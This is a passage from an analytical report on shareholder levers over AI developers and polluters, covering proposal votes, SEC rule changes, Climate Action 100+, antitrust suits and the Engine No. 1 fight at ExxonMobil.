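|---|---|---|---|
| A report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy demand | Amazon | 18.4% | 18 to 20% |
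| The same | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| The same | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| A report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| The same | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The founders' votes account for nearly all of the difference in support for the climate proposal, which was more than twice as high at Amazon as at the other two companies. The data proposal did best among outsiders. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, submitted it, and its wording in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* covers risks to "public welfare" as well as to the company's finances. Even so, Alphabet and Meta could each exclude it in 2027 under the current rule, because it has had two votes at both companies and fell short of 15% in the second. With 26% support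 at a company with one vote per share, it could have come back every year.

Glass Lewis also reports that a proposal for a worker-oriented advisory council on AI at Amazon received 0.001% of the vote. That would be roughly 100,000 shares out of more than ten billion. Even very unpopular proposals normally do far better, so either the figure is an error or the proposal was missing from the form that most shareholders returned. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of what Amazon's shareholders think of worker councils.

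Neither Glass Lewis nor Zepralka and colleagues list a proposal about catastrophic risk or safety testing before a model's release. The closest subjects are misinformation, military uses and board oversight. The misinformation proposal at Alphabet did mention an "existential threat", but the phrase referred to the threat that generative AI's falsehoods pose to the technology itself. Apparently nobody has asked investors to vote on the demands that AI safety campaigners care about most, so the low votes so far don't show that investors have rejected them.

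A company would probably respond to a proposal about testing by saying that it already tests. Fortune (2024) reported that when shareholders asked for reports on AI misinformation in 2024, Meta cited its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and Alphabet cited its testing before launch. Both boards urged investors to vote no. Glass Lewis concludes that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. A developer that had skipped a test required by its own safety framework would be a good target. The climate proposals similarly hold companies to emissions goals they set themselves.

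Support from ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, would also help. Cooley found that social proposals averaged 34% of the vote when ISS backed them and 10% when it didn't, though ISS may back better proposals to begin with. Even with ISS's backing, a safety proposal would probably lose, but the board would find it harder to dismiss.

### How access has narrowed

Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could leave a shareholder proposal out of the proxy statement. The staff's answer, called a no-action letter, was not binding, but it usually settled the matter cheaply. In January 2024, ExxonMobil bypassed this process and sued Arjuna Capital and Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group, in federal court in Texas over a proposal to cut emissions faster. Earlier versions had won about 27% of the vote in 2022 and about 10% in 2023. ExxonMobil argued, among other things,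 that the 2023 result fell short of the 15% needed to resubmit a proposal after a second vote.

The two investors withdrew the proposal within two weeks, but ExxonMobil kept suing. In May the judge dismissed the claim against Follow This because the court had no jurisdiction over it. He dismissed the rest in June, after Arjuna promised not to file another climate proposal at the company. No court decided whether ExxonMobil could have excluded the proposal, but the company still got what it wanted. Small investors learned that filing a 500-word proposal could lead to months of litigation against one of the world's largest companies.

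On November 17, 2025, the SEC's staff said they would stop judging nearly all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals, citing a backlog after a government shutdown. Companies could still get a letter saying the staff had no objection, but the staff no longer examined the merits. On August 14, 2026, the staff ended those letters too, according to *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026). A company must still give notice of its reasons for excluding a proposal, but a shareholder who disagrees now has to go to court.

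Zepralka and colleagues found no sign that companies in general excluded proposals at a much higher rate in 2026. Fear of lawsuits may have restrained them. But none of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude that year reached a vote. In 2025 Amazon had tried to exclude 12. SEC staff agreed to five of those exclusions, and shareholders withdrew three proposals and voted on the other four. The number of proposals filed across the market fell from 951 to about 789.

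Texas went further with Senate Bill 1057, in force since September 2025. It lets listed companies that are headquartered in the state or listed on a Texas exchange limit proposals to shareholders who have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months. Those shareholders must also ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. The $1 million threshold is 500 times the lowest federal minimum. It isn't clear that a state can limit shareholders' rights under the federal Rule 14a-8 while that rule stands. In 1947 a federal appeals court refused to let a company use its own bylaws to keep proposals off the ballot. Without the federal rule, this obstacle to the Texas limits would disappear.

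On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed removing that rule. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave state law and companies' governing documents to determine who can put what to a vote. It would also make it easier for management to defeat a proposal that a shareholder raises at a meeting without getting it into the company's proxy materials. Management could vote against it on behalf of everyone who returned the company's proxy form, except those who ticked a box to prevent this.

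The rule was still in force at the start of December. Public comments had closed on November 20, and the commissioners had yet to take a final vote, which could come before the 2027 meetings, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a guide for investors lobbying Congress against the change. Webb and Gambetta (2026) report in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* that opponents could sue and get the repeal paused.

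### The argument over the rule

SEC chairman Paul Atkins bases much of his case for repealing Rule 14a-8 on the law. In his *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), he argues that Congress never authorized the SEC to decide which questions shareholders may vote on, and that this power belongs to the states. He expects competition between states to produce sensible rules. But the appeals court in the 1947 case upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule, so his reading is far from certain to prevail. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) also gives separate policy reasons for repeal, which might survive even if a court rejected the legal argument.

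Other critics object to who files proposals and why. At a company worth $1 trillion, someone with $2,000 of stock owns one part in 500 million, yet can make every other owner consider a proposal. Many proposals are political, and Glass Lewis describes one 2026 ballot that covered work visas, human rights in Gaza, antisemitism and child safety, among other subjects. Both sides of American politics now use the rule this way. About a fifth of the proposals voted on in 2026 came from opponents of environmental and social investing, and these averaged 5% support, according to Cooley.

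The SEC estimates that repeal would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. The saving per proposal is a weak argument for repeal at the largest AI developers, since it is less than the price of a few graphics processors. As You Sow replies that companies are only being asked to print a quarter of a page. McRitchie complains that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits, and cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price. That finding supports keeping the rule for governance proposals, but it doesn't show that AI proposals make shareholders richer, since none has passed.

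The proponents' better argument is that small shareholders have no other way to get the same access. Atkins expects some of them would send out their own voting documents if the rule disappeared, but at a company with millions of shareholders that costs far more than filing a proposal. State law may not help either. Delaware lets shareholders conduct "any other proper business" at an annual meeting without defining it, and the Congressional Research Service found that neither the state's statute nor its courts had clearly settled whether advisory proposals qualify. Webb and Gambetta report fears that states would compete for companies by weakening shareholders' rights, and the Texas law suggests that this competition has already begun.

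### Which developers a proposal can reach

Campaigners can't use Rule 14a-8 to file proposals at OpenAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, because the public can't buy their shares. Alibaba is listed in New York, but the SEC exempts foreign companies of its kind from the proxy rules.

Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic stock on its first day of trading can't file a proposal until November 2027, which in practice means the 2028 annual meeting. Investors who held voting shares before the listing may be able to file sooner. Cooley found that in 2026 no company that had gone public after 2021 received a publicized proposal, so newly listed companies seem to attract few proposals anyway. SpaceX's public shareholders face a similar wait, and as a Texas company it could also adopt the $1 million minimum if the federal rule is eliminated. Shareholders could then easily meet the requirement to ask holders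 of 67% of the votes, since Elon Musk alone has more than that.

Shareholders can already file proposals at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, but they can win a vote only at the last two. Of those two, Microsoft looks like the better place to try a proposal on safety testing. A proposal there on AI training data received about 36% of the vote in December 2024. Microsoft has since agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027, to settle a request from the National Legal and Policy Center, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). That agreement may outlast the federal rule on shareholder proposals.

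## Investor coalitions and Climate Action 100+

Shareholders never vote on most of what investors ask of companies. A pension fund usually asks for a meeting first and files a proposal only if the talks fail. But a fund with half a percent of the shares has little influence in a meeting, and any change it wins also benefits every other shareholder, including those who paid nothing for the work. Investors form coalitions to address both problems.

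The largest investor coalition on climate is Climate Action 100+, which 225 investors launched in December 2017 to press the companies that emit the most greenhouse gas. By 2023 it had more than 700 members managing $68 trillion. Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, calculated that members held an average of 4% of the target companies' shares at launch and 19.5% by 2023, largely because BlackRock and other big American asset managers joined in 2020.

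### How the coalition works

The founders took their first 100 targets from a 2015 database of corporate emissions. In June 2018 they added 61 companies, including Walmart and BMW, that they considered important to the move away from fossil fuels, but they published no clear criteria for choosing them. The list now has about 165 "focus companies". The coalition has said these companies account for 80% of the world's industrial emissions, but that figure is probably too high because it counts some emissions more than once. Emissions from gasoline, for example, can count toward both the oil company that sold it and the carmaker whose customers burned it.

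Each focus company has one or more lead investors, who run the talks, and others who support them. The investors ask every company to make its board responsible for climate risk, cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, and disclose its climate risks in a standard format. Until 2023, they asked only for emissions targets, not the cuts themselves.

Since March 2021 the coalition has also published the Net Zero Company Benchmark, in which outside research groups assess each company on criteria such as its targets, spending and lobbying. It resembles Greenpeace's scorecards, except that its main readers own shares in the companies and can use it to decide how to vote. If talks with a company make no progress, a member can vote against its directors or support another shareholder's proposal.

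Climate Action 100+ can't promise a company how its members will vote or whether they will buy, hold or sell shares. *Progress Update 2025* (2025) opens with a disclaimer that members make these decisions independently. American securities law explains much of the wording. Shareholders who agree to vote or trade together can count as a single owner, and an owner of more than 5% of a company has to make extra disclosures. The coalition can therefore warn a company only that many members might separately reach the same decision.

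ShareAction, a British charity that campaigns for responsible investment, has criticized Climate Action 100+ for revealing too little about what lead investors do and for not escalating enough when talks fail. The coalition says each member chooses its own tactics. This independence keeps members out of legal trouble, but it also lets an investor advertise its membership and do almost nothing.

### The universal owner

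Members justify this work as protecting their returns. Many argue that a universal owner, an investor with holdings across the whole market, gains when one company spends money to prevent larger losses at other companies.

The argument fits in one line:

*investor's gain = s × (D − C) − K*

Here *s* is the fraction of every listed company the investor owns, *C* is what a change costs the company that makes it, *D* is the damage other listed companies avoid, and *K* is what the investor spends on persuasion. Suppose an oil company could make a change that costs it $1 billion and saves other listed companies $1.5 billion. An investor who owns 1% of every listed company gains $5 million, minus the cost of persuasion, while one who owns 1% of only the oil company loses $10 million.

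The fund managers with the largest holdings have little reason to act on this, because the gain goes to their clients. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn $2,500 from an extra $5 million in assets, less than the cost of one good meeting. A pension fund that invests its own money keeps the whole gain, which may be why pension funds have often been more committed to climate engagement than index managers.

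*D* also excludes harm to anyone who isn't a listed company, such as a subsistence farmer, so even a perfectly rational universal owner would ask for less than society needs. *D* shrinks if a competitor takes over the business. When a listed oil company pumps less, a state-owned one may make up the difference, and the universal owner then loses profit without any cut in total output.

The most awkward objection is that the same arithmetic can justify a cartel. Someone who owns every coal company gains if they all mine less and the price rises, even if the climate doesn't benefit. Texas and its allies have based a lawsuit on this argument.

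### What the talks achieved

In the latest available benchmark results, released in October 2025, the 164 companies assessed did much better on promises than on plans to carry them out (Climate Action 100+, 2025). The table combines these results with headline figures from the progress update.

| What the company has done | Share of focus companies |
|---|---|
| Shown that its board oversees climate risk | 91% |
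| Set a medium-term emissions target | 85% |
| Committed to standard climate disclosure | 81% |
| Set a long-term emissions target | 80% |
| Cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy over three years | 69% |
| Set a short-term emissions target | 41% |
| Cut emissions intensity in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C | 32% |
| Published a credible plan for meeting its later targets | 8% |
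| Lobbied in line with the Paris Agreement | 2% |

Even the 69% is less impressive than it looks, because for oil companies it omits emissions from the fuel their customers burn. The coalition also found large gaps in what companies disclose about spending on their plans. In March 2025 RWE, a German utility whose coal closures the coalition's investors have welcomed, announced that it would cut its planned investment through 2030 by €10 billion. It cited policy uncertainty, especially in the United States.

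Large emitters also face pressure from regulators, customers and other campaigns, so these percentages don't measure the coalition's effect. Hastreiter tried to isolate that effect by comparing how much focus companies changed after the launch with how much other large emitters in the same industries changed. His data covered the annual reports of 425 companies and the emissions and targets of 226.

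| Outcome | Extra change at focus companies |
|---|---|
| Climate content in annual reports | 0.17 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Emissions per unit of output | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Target for 2025 | 0.06 standard deviations more ambitious, indistinguishable from zero |
| Target for 2035 | 0.30 standard deviations more ambitious |
| Target for 2050 | 0.66 standard deviations more ambitious |

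Most of the effect on targets came from the 61 companies that investors hand-picked. Their 2050 targets became 1.16 standard deviations more ambitious than those of the comparison group, compared with a only marginally significant 0.42 for the original 100. Investors may have picked companies that were about to set targets anyway. They may also have picked companies they could persuade, and some of the investors Hastreiter interviewed described doing so as part of the skill. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

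The original 100 companies are a fairer test because they were selected using a database, and the selection was somewhat arbitrary. Only 46 focus companies were among the 100 largest emitters in another database. Hastreiter detected very little effect of the coalition on the original 100.

Hastreiter also found no reliable sign that the coalition had more effect where its members owned more of the company, which casts doubt on measuring its power by its members' trillions of dollars in assets. He works for a research center that supplies the coalition with data, but any resulting bias would more likely have favored the coalition. His findings call for caution mainly because his emissions figures end in 2022, before the coalition began asking for actual cuts. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, he has stressed that the results don't show that collective engagement is ineffective.

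Other researchers are more positive. Kevin Chuah of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues found that focus companies did reduce their emissions intensity, particularly in countries with more climate laws. Chuah's work features in *Does Shareholder Engagement Reduce Emissions?*, a podcast from the Investor Group on Climate Change, which is one of the five networks that coordinate the coalition. To calculate intensity, Chuah's team divided emissions by a financial measure and left out the emissions of suppliers and customers. Hastreiter thinks this measure is unreliable, since a jump in oil prices makes an oil company look cleaner. But he still found no clear effect when he divided by revenue himself, so the disagreement probably has more to do with which companies each study used for comparison.

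*Climate Risk Engagements* (2026), a study of investors' talks with companies about climate, also links such talks to more disclosure, more targets and a modest fall in emissions intensity. Talks about social issues had no such effect, which makes it less likely that investors had simply chosen well-run companies to talk to. When a company did nothing, investors tended to approach it again and vote against its directors.

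The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment summarized by Altiorem, an online library of sustainable finance research. A provider of stock indexes wrote to some companies and not others, asking them to commit to a science-based emissions target and warning that they could be dropped from an index if they didn't. After a year, 21% of the companies that got the letter had committed, compared with 15.7% of the rest. That is about one extra commitment for every 19 letters, an excellent result for so little effort. But the share with independently verified targets was about the same in both groups, at 4.0% and 4.5%.

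The value of a commitment depends on whether the company acts on it. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) compared companies that adopted long-term net-zero targets with similar ones that hadn't, and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. A chief executive gives up almost nothing by setting a target for 2050, because someone else will be running the company by then.

### The retreat

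In June 2023 the coalition started a second phase in which members would press companies for actual emissions cuts. In February 2024, the asset managers of JPMorgan and State Street left, as did the bond manager PIMCO, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting and engagement. JPMorgan said it had built its own team and no longer needed the coalition. Goldman Sachs's asset manager left in August 2024.

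By one count, 71 investors left after June 2023. New members replaced many of them, but the total still fell from more than 700 to somewhat over 600, and the newcomers were much smaller. If Hastreiter is right that the coalition's size added little to its influence in talks with companies, the exits may have weakened it less in those talks than one would think from the headlines. They weakened it more in shareholder votes, where a manager that holds 5% of a company has more votes than a hundred small pension funds.

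Climate Action 100+ had been under political pressure for some time. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee demanded documents from the coalition and its members, and in June 2024 they published a report accusing it of acting as a "climate cartel". That November, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less. Two more states joined later. Vanguard had never been a member of Climate Action 100+, though it had belonged to a related group for asset managers until 2022.

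The case depends on two antitrust laws. The Clayton Act forbids buying or using shares in ways that may substantially reduce competition, with an exception for passive investors. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. In August 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, treating the ordinary activities of an investor coalition as possible evidence of a conspiracy. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* records that he cited the managers' membership of climate groups, their public statements, and their votes against coal company directors over poor climate disclosure. He was deciding only whether the states had described a plausible violation, not whether one took place.

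Vanguard settled a Texas coal antitrust suit in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it will not urge any company to cut carbon emissions, and it will not threaten to sell shares to influence a company on any subject. It also agreed to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, one of the networks behind Climate Action 100+, and to stay out of groups that advocate specific output or emissions targets. *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that these terms largely match what asset managers already do. That is true of the promise to vote for the financial benefit of a fund's investors, but harder to believe of the promise not to recommend emissions cuts, which would apply even if a cut would make the company more profitable.

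BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the suit. In May they asked the judge to narrow it, arguing that too many other markets and people stood between their investments and the price of electricity, according to *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit* (Perera, 2026). NTD's *Vanguard, World's 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* reports that the aim is to hold a trial in 2028. Texas may be less eager to pursue the case by then, because its attorney general's office, which leads the suit, will change parties, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. The other states could continue without Texas, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have filed in support.

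Federal regulators have also made it riskier for a large investor to threaten a company with its votes. An investor with more than 5% of a listed company can normally file a short disclosure form if it isn't seeking to influence control of the company. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that an investor could lose this right by pressuring management, for example by making its support for directors depend on whether the company adopts its recommendation. It would then have to file a much longer form, detailing its plans and recent trades, for every company where this applied, which would be a heavy burden for an index manager. An investor may still explain its views and how they affect its votes. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say. Most pension funds hold far less than 5%, so the guidance affects them less, as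 long as they don't act as a group.

### Investor groups on AI

Climate Action 100+ has no category for technology companies, though its list includes Duke Energy and other utilities that supply data centers. Investors' work on AI is newer and smaller than their work on climate. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that recently took over grading climate governance for Climate Action 100+ (2026), coordinates a coalition on ethical AI that grew out of work it began in 2022. The coalition includes civil society groups, along with investors that together manage trillions of dollars. It asks technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI and explain how they apply them, including who is responsible and how the companies assess the effects on human rights.

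More technology companies have published such principles since 2022. ChatGPT also came out that year, and companies everywhere began writing AI policies, so investors should not get all the credit for the increase. Nobody has yet compared the companies the coalition targeted with similar companies it did not target, as Hastreiter did for climate.

Some large funds have published their own expectations. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which makes it as close to a universal owner as any investor. In 2023 its manager asked companies to make their boards accountable for AI, be transparent about how they use it, and manage the risks. The manager also supported the 2024 proposal on AI at Apple. All these requests are easy to meet, and none would require an AI developer to delay a model.

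### Whether universal owners want slower AI

In some ways the universal-owner argument applies better to AI than to climate. Investors have fewer companies to persuade, and a serious accident could happen within a few years, while much of the damage from today's emissions will come after the current fund managers have retired.

But cheap and capable AI also raises profits at other companies, and coal smoke does not. The formula needs another term, *B*, for what the rest of the market loses if a developer slows down:

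*investor's gain = s × (D − C − B) − K*

Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion and an accident could destroy a fifth of that value. If a six-month delay at one developer would lower the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points, the delay is worth $20 billion to the market. A universal owner should want the delay if its only cost is $15 billion to the developer, but oppose it if it also costs other companies $10 billion in lost productivity. If the delay lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would be worth $200 billion, and a universal owner should want it despite both costs.

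So the argument is very strong for investors who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and that one developer's delay would make it less likely, but weak for everyone else. It also understates the worst outcomes, because an investor can't lose more than the whole portfolio, while human extinction would be far worse than losing the entire value of the stock market.

Universal owners also have much more money in AI than they ever had in coal. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, while energy companies made up around 3%. The largest fund managers also have their own business interests in AI. Texas blacklisted BlackRock until 2025 over its environmental policies. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the company has returned to favor with the state's leaders while investing in data centers and the gas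 plants that power them. One BlackRock executive called the data center boom a "generational" opportunity. These investments would make BlackRock an unlikely leader for a coalition that wanted to slow the boom.

Antitrust law makes asking for a slowdown riskier still. Investors who asked Google, Meta and Microsoft to limit training would be asking competitors to restrict output, which is much closer to what Texas says happened with coal than asking them to publish test results would be. Vanguard's promise to avoid groups that advocate output targets might cover such a coalition, though no court has interpreted it. A coalition could reduce the risk by asking only for testing and disclosure, or by supporting a law that limits every developer, since lobbying for a law is generally well protected from antitrust claims.

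### Developers that can't lose a vote

Climate Action 100+ has long dealt with companies whose other shareholders can't outvote the owner, because several of its targets, including India's largest power company, NTPC, belong to governments. Its investors could not get NTPC to promise net-zero emissions earlier than India's national date of 2070. They did learn more about the company's plans, which include 60 gigawatts of renewable power by 2032, but the coalition doesn't show that NTPC adopted those plans because of the talks. A similar coalition at Meta or SpaceX would probably also get polite meetings and better information, but no concession that the founder dislikes.

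Most investors can't become OpenAI shareholders until the company lists, and even then they would probably be outvoted. Some pension funds may hold small stakes through private funds, but these rarely give them a say in how the company is run. A coalition's best opportunity would be in the months before the share sale, and it would need to say publicly which safeguards its members want before they buy.

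It could also work through Microsoft and Amazon, where outside shareholders can win votes. Investors could ask the two boards what safety terms the companies include in their contracts to supply AI developers with computing power, and what the companies would do if a developer broke its own safety framework.

A coalition could also raise lobbying, even with a founder. Climate Action 100+ investors pressed Unilever on it in 2023, and the company later published a review of the climate positions of 27 trade associations it belonged to. A year later, 18 associations had no position that conflicted with Unilever's, up from 13. Unilever sells food and household goods, so stricter climate laws threaten it much less than a limit on training would threaten an AI developer. But developers that say they would accept rules binding on everyone have little excuse for refusing to publish the same kind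 of review.

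## The Engine No. 1 board election at ExxonMobil

When talks with a company fail, an investor can try to replace its directors. Engine No. 1, an investment firm less than a year old, did this at ExxonMobil in May 2021. It owned about 0.02% of the company and won three of the 12 seats on its board. Environmentalists celebrated the result as a climate victory, but ExxonMobil now produces more oil and gas than it did before the vote.

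### The case for new directors

On December 7, 2020, Engine No. 1 sent ExxonMobil's board a letter and announced that it would nominate four directors. It wanted the company to add directors with energy experience, apply stricter tests to new spending, seriously consider clean energy in its planning, and tie executive pay more closely to shareholders' gains. Most of these demands would have appealed to an investor with no interest in the climate.

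Such investors had good reason to complain about ExxonMobil's record. Its market value had halved since 2010 and its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion, according to the business school case study *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021). In November 2020 the company announced write-offs of about $20 billion. Its returns to shareholders had trailed those of BP, Chevron, Shell and Total over three, five and ten years, as Engine No. 1 (2021) pointed out in its proxy statement, the document it used to ask shareholders for their votes.

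Engine No. 1 linked climate change to this record through the cost of new oil. By its estimate, ExxonMobil was investing in reserves that would pay off only above $87 a barrel, while its competitors' reserves broke even at $47 to $60. If climate policy cut demand, the oil that was most expensive to produce would become worthless first. But at $60 a barrel, those projects would lose money even without climate policy. So investors who wanted lower emissions and those who wanted bigger dividends could both vote to stop them.

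The board also had an obvious gap. None of its independent directors had worked elsewhere in the energy industry. Engine No. 1 offered four people who had:

- Gregory Goff had run the refiner Andeavor, whose shares returned 1,224% during his eight years, compared with 55% for the American energy sector.
- Kaisa Hietala had built up the renewable fuels business of Neste, a Finnish refiner.
- Alexander Karsner had been an assistant secretary of energy and was a strategist at X, Alphabet's research lab.
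- Anders Runevad had turned around Vestas, a Danish maker of wind turbines.

CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, backed all four of Engine No. 1's nominees on the first day of the campaign. It owned more than $300 million of ExxonMobil stock, several times as much as Engine No. 1 did.

### ExxonMobil's defense

ExxonMobil never interviewed Engine No. 1's four board candidates. Engine No. 1 says that in January an adviser to the company offered the fund an early look at some forthcoming announcements and a share of the credit for them, but no board seats. On a video call on January 22, Kenneth Frazier, ExxonMobil's lead independent director, said the candidates weren't qualified, and Charlie Penner, who ran the campaign, insisted on all four seats, according to the New York Times article *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge Fund* (2021). Frazier wanted people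 who had run very large global companies. Penner's side replied that such people had overseen a decade of poor returns.

The company made concessions of its own choosing. It announced new emissions targets a week after the letter, though it said it had been working on them since early 2020. In February it created a business to sell carbon capture. It also appointed three new directors, including a former head of Malaysia's state oil company and Jeffrey Ubben, who ran a fund focused on environmental and social problems. Van Wert reports that the appointments won over D.E. Shaw, a much better-known hedge fund that had been pressing ExxonMobil separately about its spending.

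ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2021 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2021) defended the board as diverse and regularly refreshed, with eight new outside directors in six years. In a later appeal, ExxonMobil warned shareholders that the rival candidates would jeopardize its "superior returns", a difficult claim to make because the stock had lost half its value.

Accounts of the fight disagree about Engine No. 1's stake and spending. Its proxy statement gives its holding as 944,044 of about 4.23 billion shares, or 0.022%. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives 0.002%, which is ten times too low. Engine No. 1 estimated in the same filing that the campaign would cost $30 million, and some accounts, including Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021), treat this budget as money spent. *Little Engine No. 1 beat Exxon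 with just $12.5 million* (Herbst-Bayliss, 2021) attributes its lower figure to people familiar with the spending, while the New York Times put the total at over $15 million. No filing establishes the final sum, but it was probably about half the budget. ExxonMobil expected to spend $35 million more than in a normal year.

Even $12.5 million was a lot to spend on such a small stake. ExxonMobil's shares had to rise by about $13 each for Engine No. 1 to break even. They rose by more than that between the letter and the vote, largely because oil prices recovered, but Engine No. 1 couldn't have counted on that. It had more to gain from the publicity, since it was about to offer funds to the public.

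### How the votes added up

Sixteen people stood for 12 seats, and the 12 with the most votes won. Each side sent shareholders its own voting card, and only the last card a shareholder returned counted. ExxonMobil's blue card listed its own 12 candidates. Engine No. 1's white card listed its own four candidates and eight of ExxonMobil's, leaving out the four directors it wanted to replace. The eight candidates on both cards were safe, so the other eight competed for the remaining four seats.

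The table combines the certified count in ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021) with the endorsements listed in *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and colleagues, 2021). It covers the two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, and the three largest fund managers.

| Candidate | Nominated by | Votes, millions | Result | Supporters among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hietala | Engine No. 1 | 1,511 | Won | ISS, BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street |
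| Goff | Engine No. 1 | 1,426 | Won | ISS, Glass Lewis, BlackRock, Vanguard |
| Karsner | Engine No. 1 | 1,218 | Won | ISS, Glass Lewis, BlackRock, State Street |
| Steven Kandarian | ExxonMobil | 1,173 | Won | |
| Douglas Oberhelman | ExxonMobil | 1,145 | Lost | |
| Wan Zulkiflee | ExxonMobil | 1,100 | Lost | |
| Samuel Palmisano | ExxonMobil | 1,098 | Lost | |
| Runevad | Engine No. 1 | 295 | Lost | None |

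Engine No. 1's own shares made up less than 0.1% of the votes for any of its winners. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street held 8.2%, 6.7% and 5.7% of the company at the end of 2020, or just under 21% together. Holders of 28% of the shares didn't vote, which raised the three managers' share of the turnout to about 29%. Subtracting the holdings of the managers that backed each winner leaves Goff with about 798 million votes, Karsner with 693 million and Hietala with 642 million. All three would have finished behind every ExxonMobil candidate. (This is a rough calculation, because managers don't control the vote on every share they hold.)

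Karsner beat Oberhelman by 73 million votes, or 1.7% of all shares. Karsner would have lost if holders of 0.9% of shares had switched from the white card to the blue one.

The fund managers mostly gave business reasons for their votes. BlackRock was worried about ExxonMobil's long-term returns and wanted directors who knew the energy industry. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021) reported that BlackRock also wanted the company to do more about the energy transition. ISS concluded that Engine No. 1's core argument was about operating performance. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, kept his seat with 94% support, so shareholders were adding expertise to the board rather than rejecting management. They also pressed the company on climate, with 64% voting the same day for a report on its climate lobbying.

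### What made the win possible

Five conditions mattered most:

- Every share carried one vote, and ExxonMobil's directors and executives together owned less than 0.09% of the stock.
- No single holder could decide the result. Individuals owned about 47% of the shares, and although those who vote tend to support management, many don't vote.
- Returns had been weak for ten years, so investors could vote for change without caring about the climate.
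- The candidates had succeeded in the industry and filled a gap in the board. Runevad, whose energy experience was all in wind power, got barely a fifth as many votes as Hietala.
- Large public pension funds vouched for a firm that nobody knew. CalPERS, which invests for California's public employees, and New York State's fund joined CalSTRS, and Penner held more than 100 meetings with institutional investors.

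Engine No. 1 could win because each ExxonMobil share carried one vote, and it probably won mainly because of the company's poor returns. Van Wert notes that BlackRock and Vanguard supported fewer than 5% of environmental, social and governance proposals between 2015 and 2019. They would have been very unlikely to vote to remove directors on the climate argument alone.

ExxonMobil has since made it harder to repeat Engine No. 1's win. In September 2025 it invited individual shareholders to give it a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. According to City of Hollywood (2025), a lawsuit challenging the program, shareholders who sign up can exclude director elections and large mergers from the instruction, and can leave the program at any time. If holders of another 1.7% of the shares had signed such an instruction covering the 2021 election, Oberhelman would have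 kept his seat. In May 2026 the company also asked shareholders to approve moving its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Vanguard's *ExxonMobil redomiciliation* (2026) explains that both of its voting teams supported the move, partly because ExxonMobil had kept important shareholder rights and had not adopted the high ownership thresholds that Texas allows.

### What ExxonMobil did afterward

ExxonMobil's plans changed in several ways after the vote. A barrel of oil equivalent is a unit that counts natural gas by its energy content. Emissions intensity means emissions per unit of output.

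| | Before the vote | Since the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Output, in barrels of oil equivalent a day | About 3.8 million in 2020 | 4.5 million so far in 2026, with targets of 5 million for 2027 and 5.5 million for 2030 |
| Low-carbon spending | $3 billion planned over five years | $30 billion planned for 2025 to 2030, later cut to $20 billion |
| Emissions targets | Intensity of oil and gas production 15 to 20% below its 2016 level by 2025 | Company-wide intensity targets for 2030, which it expects to meet in 2026 |
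| Capital spending | About $25 billion a year planned through 2025 | $28 to $30 billion planned for 2027 |

In May 2024 ExxonMobil completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which more than doubled its production in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. A year earlier it had agreed to buy Denbury, which owned a network of carbon dioxide pipelines, for about $4.9 billion.

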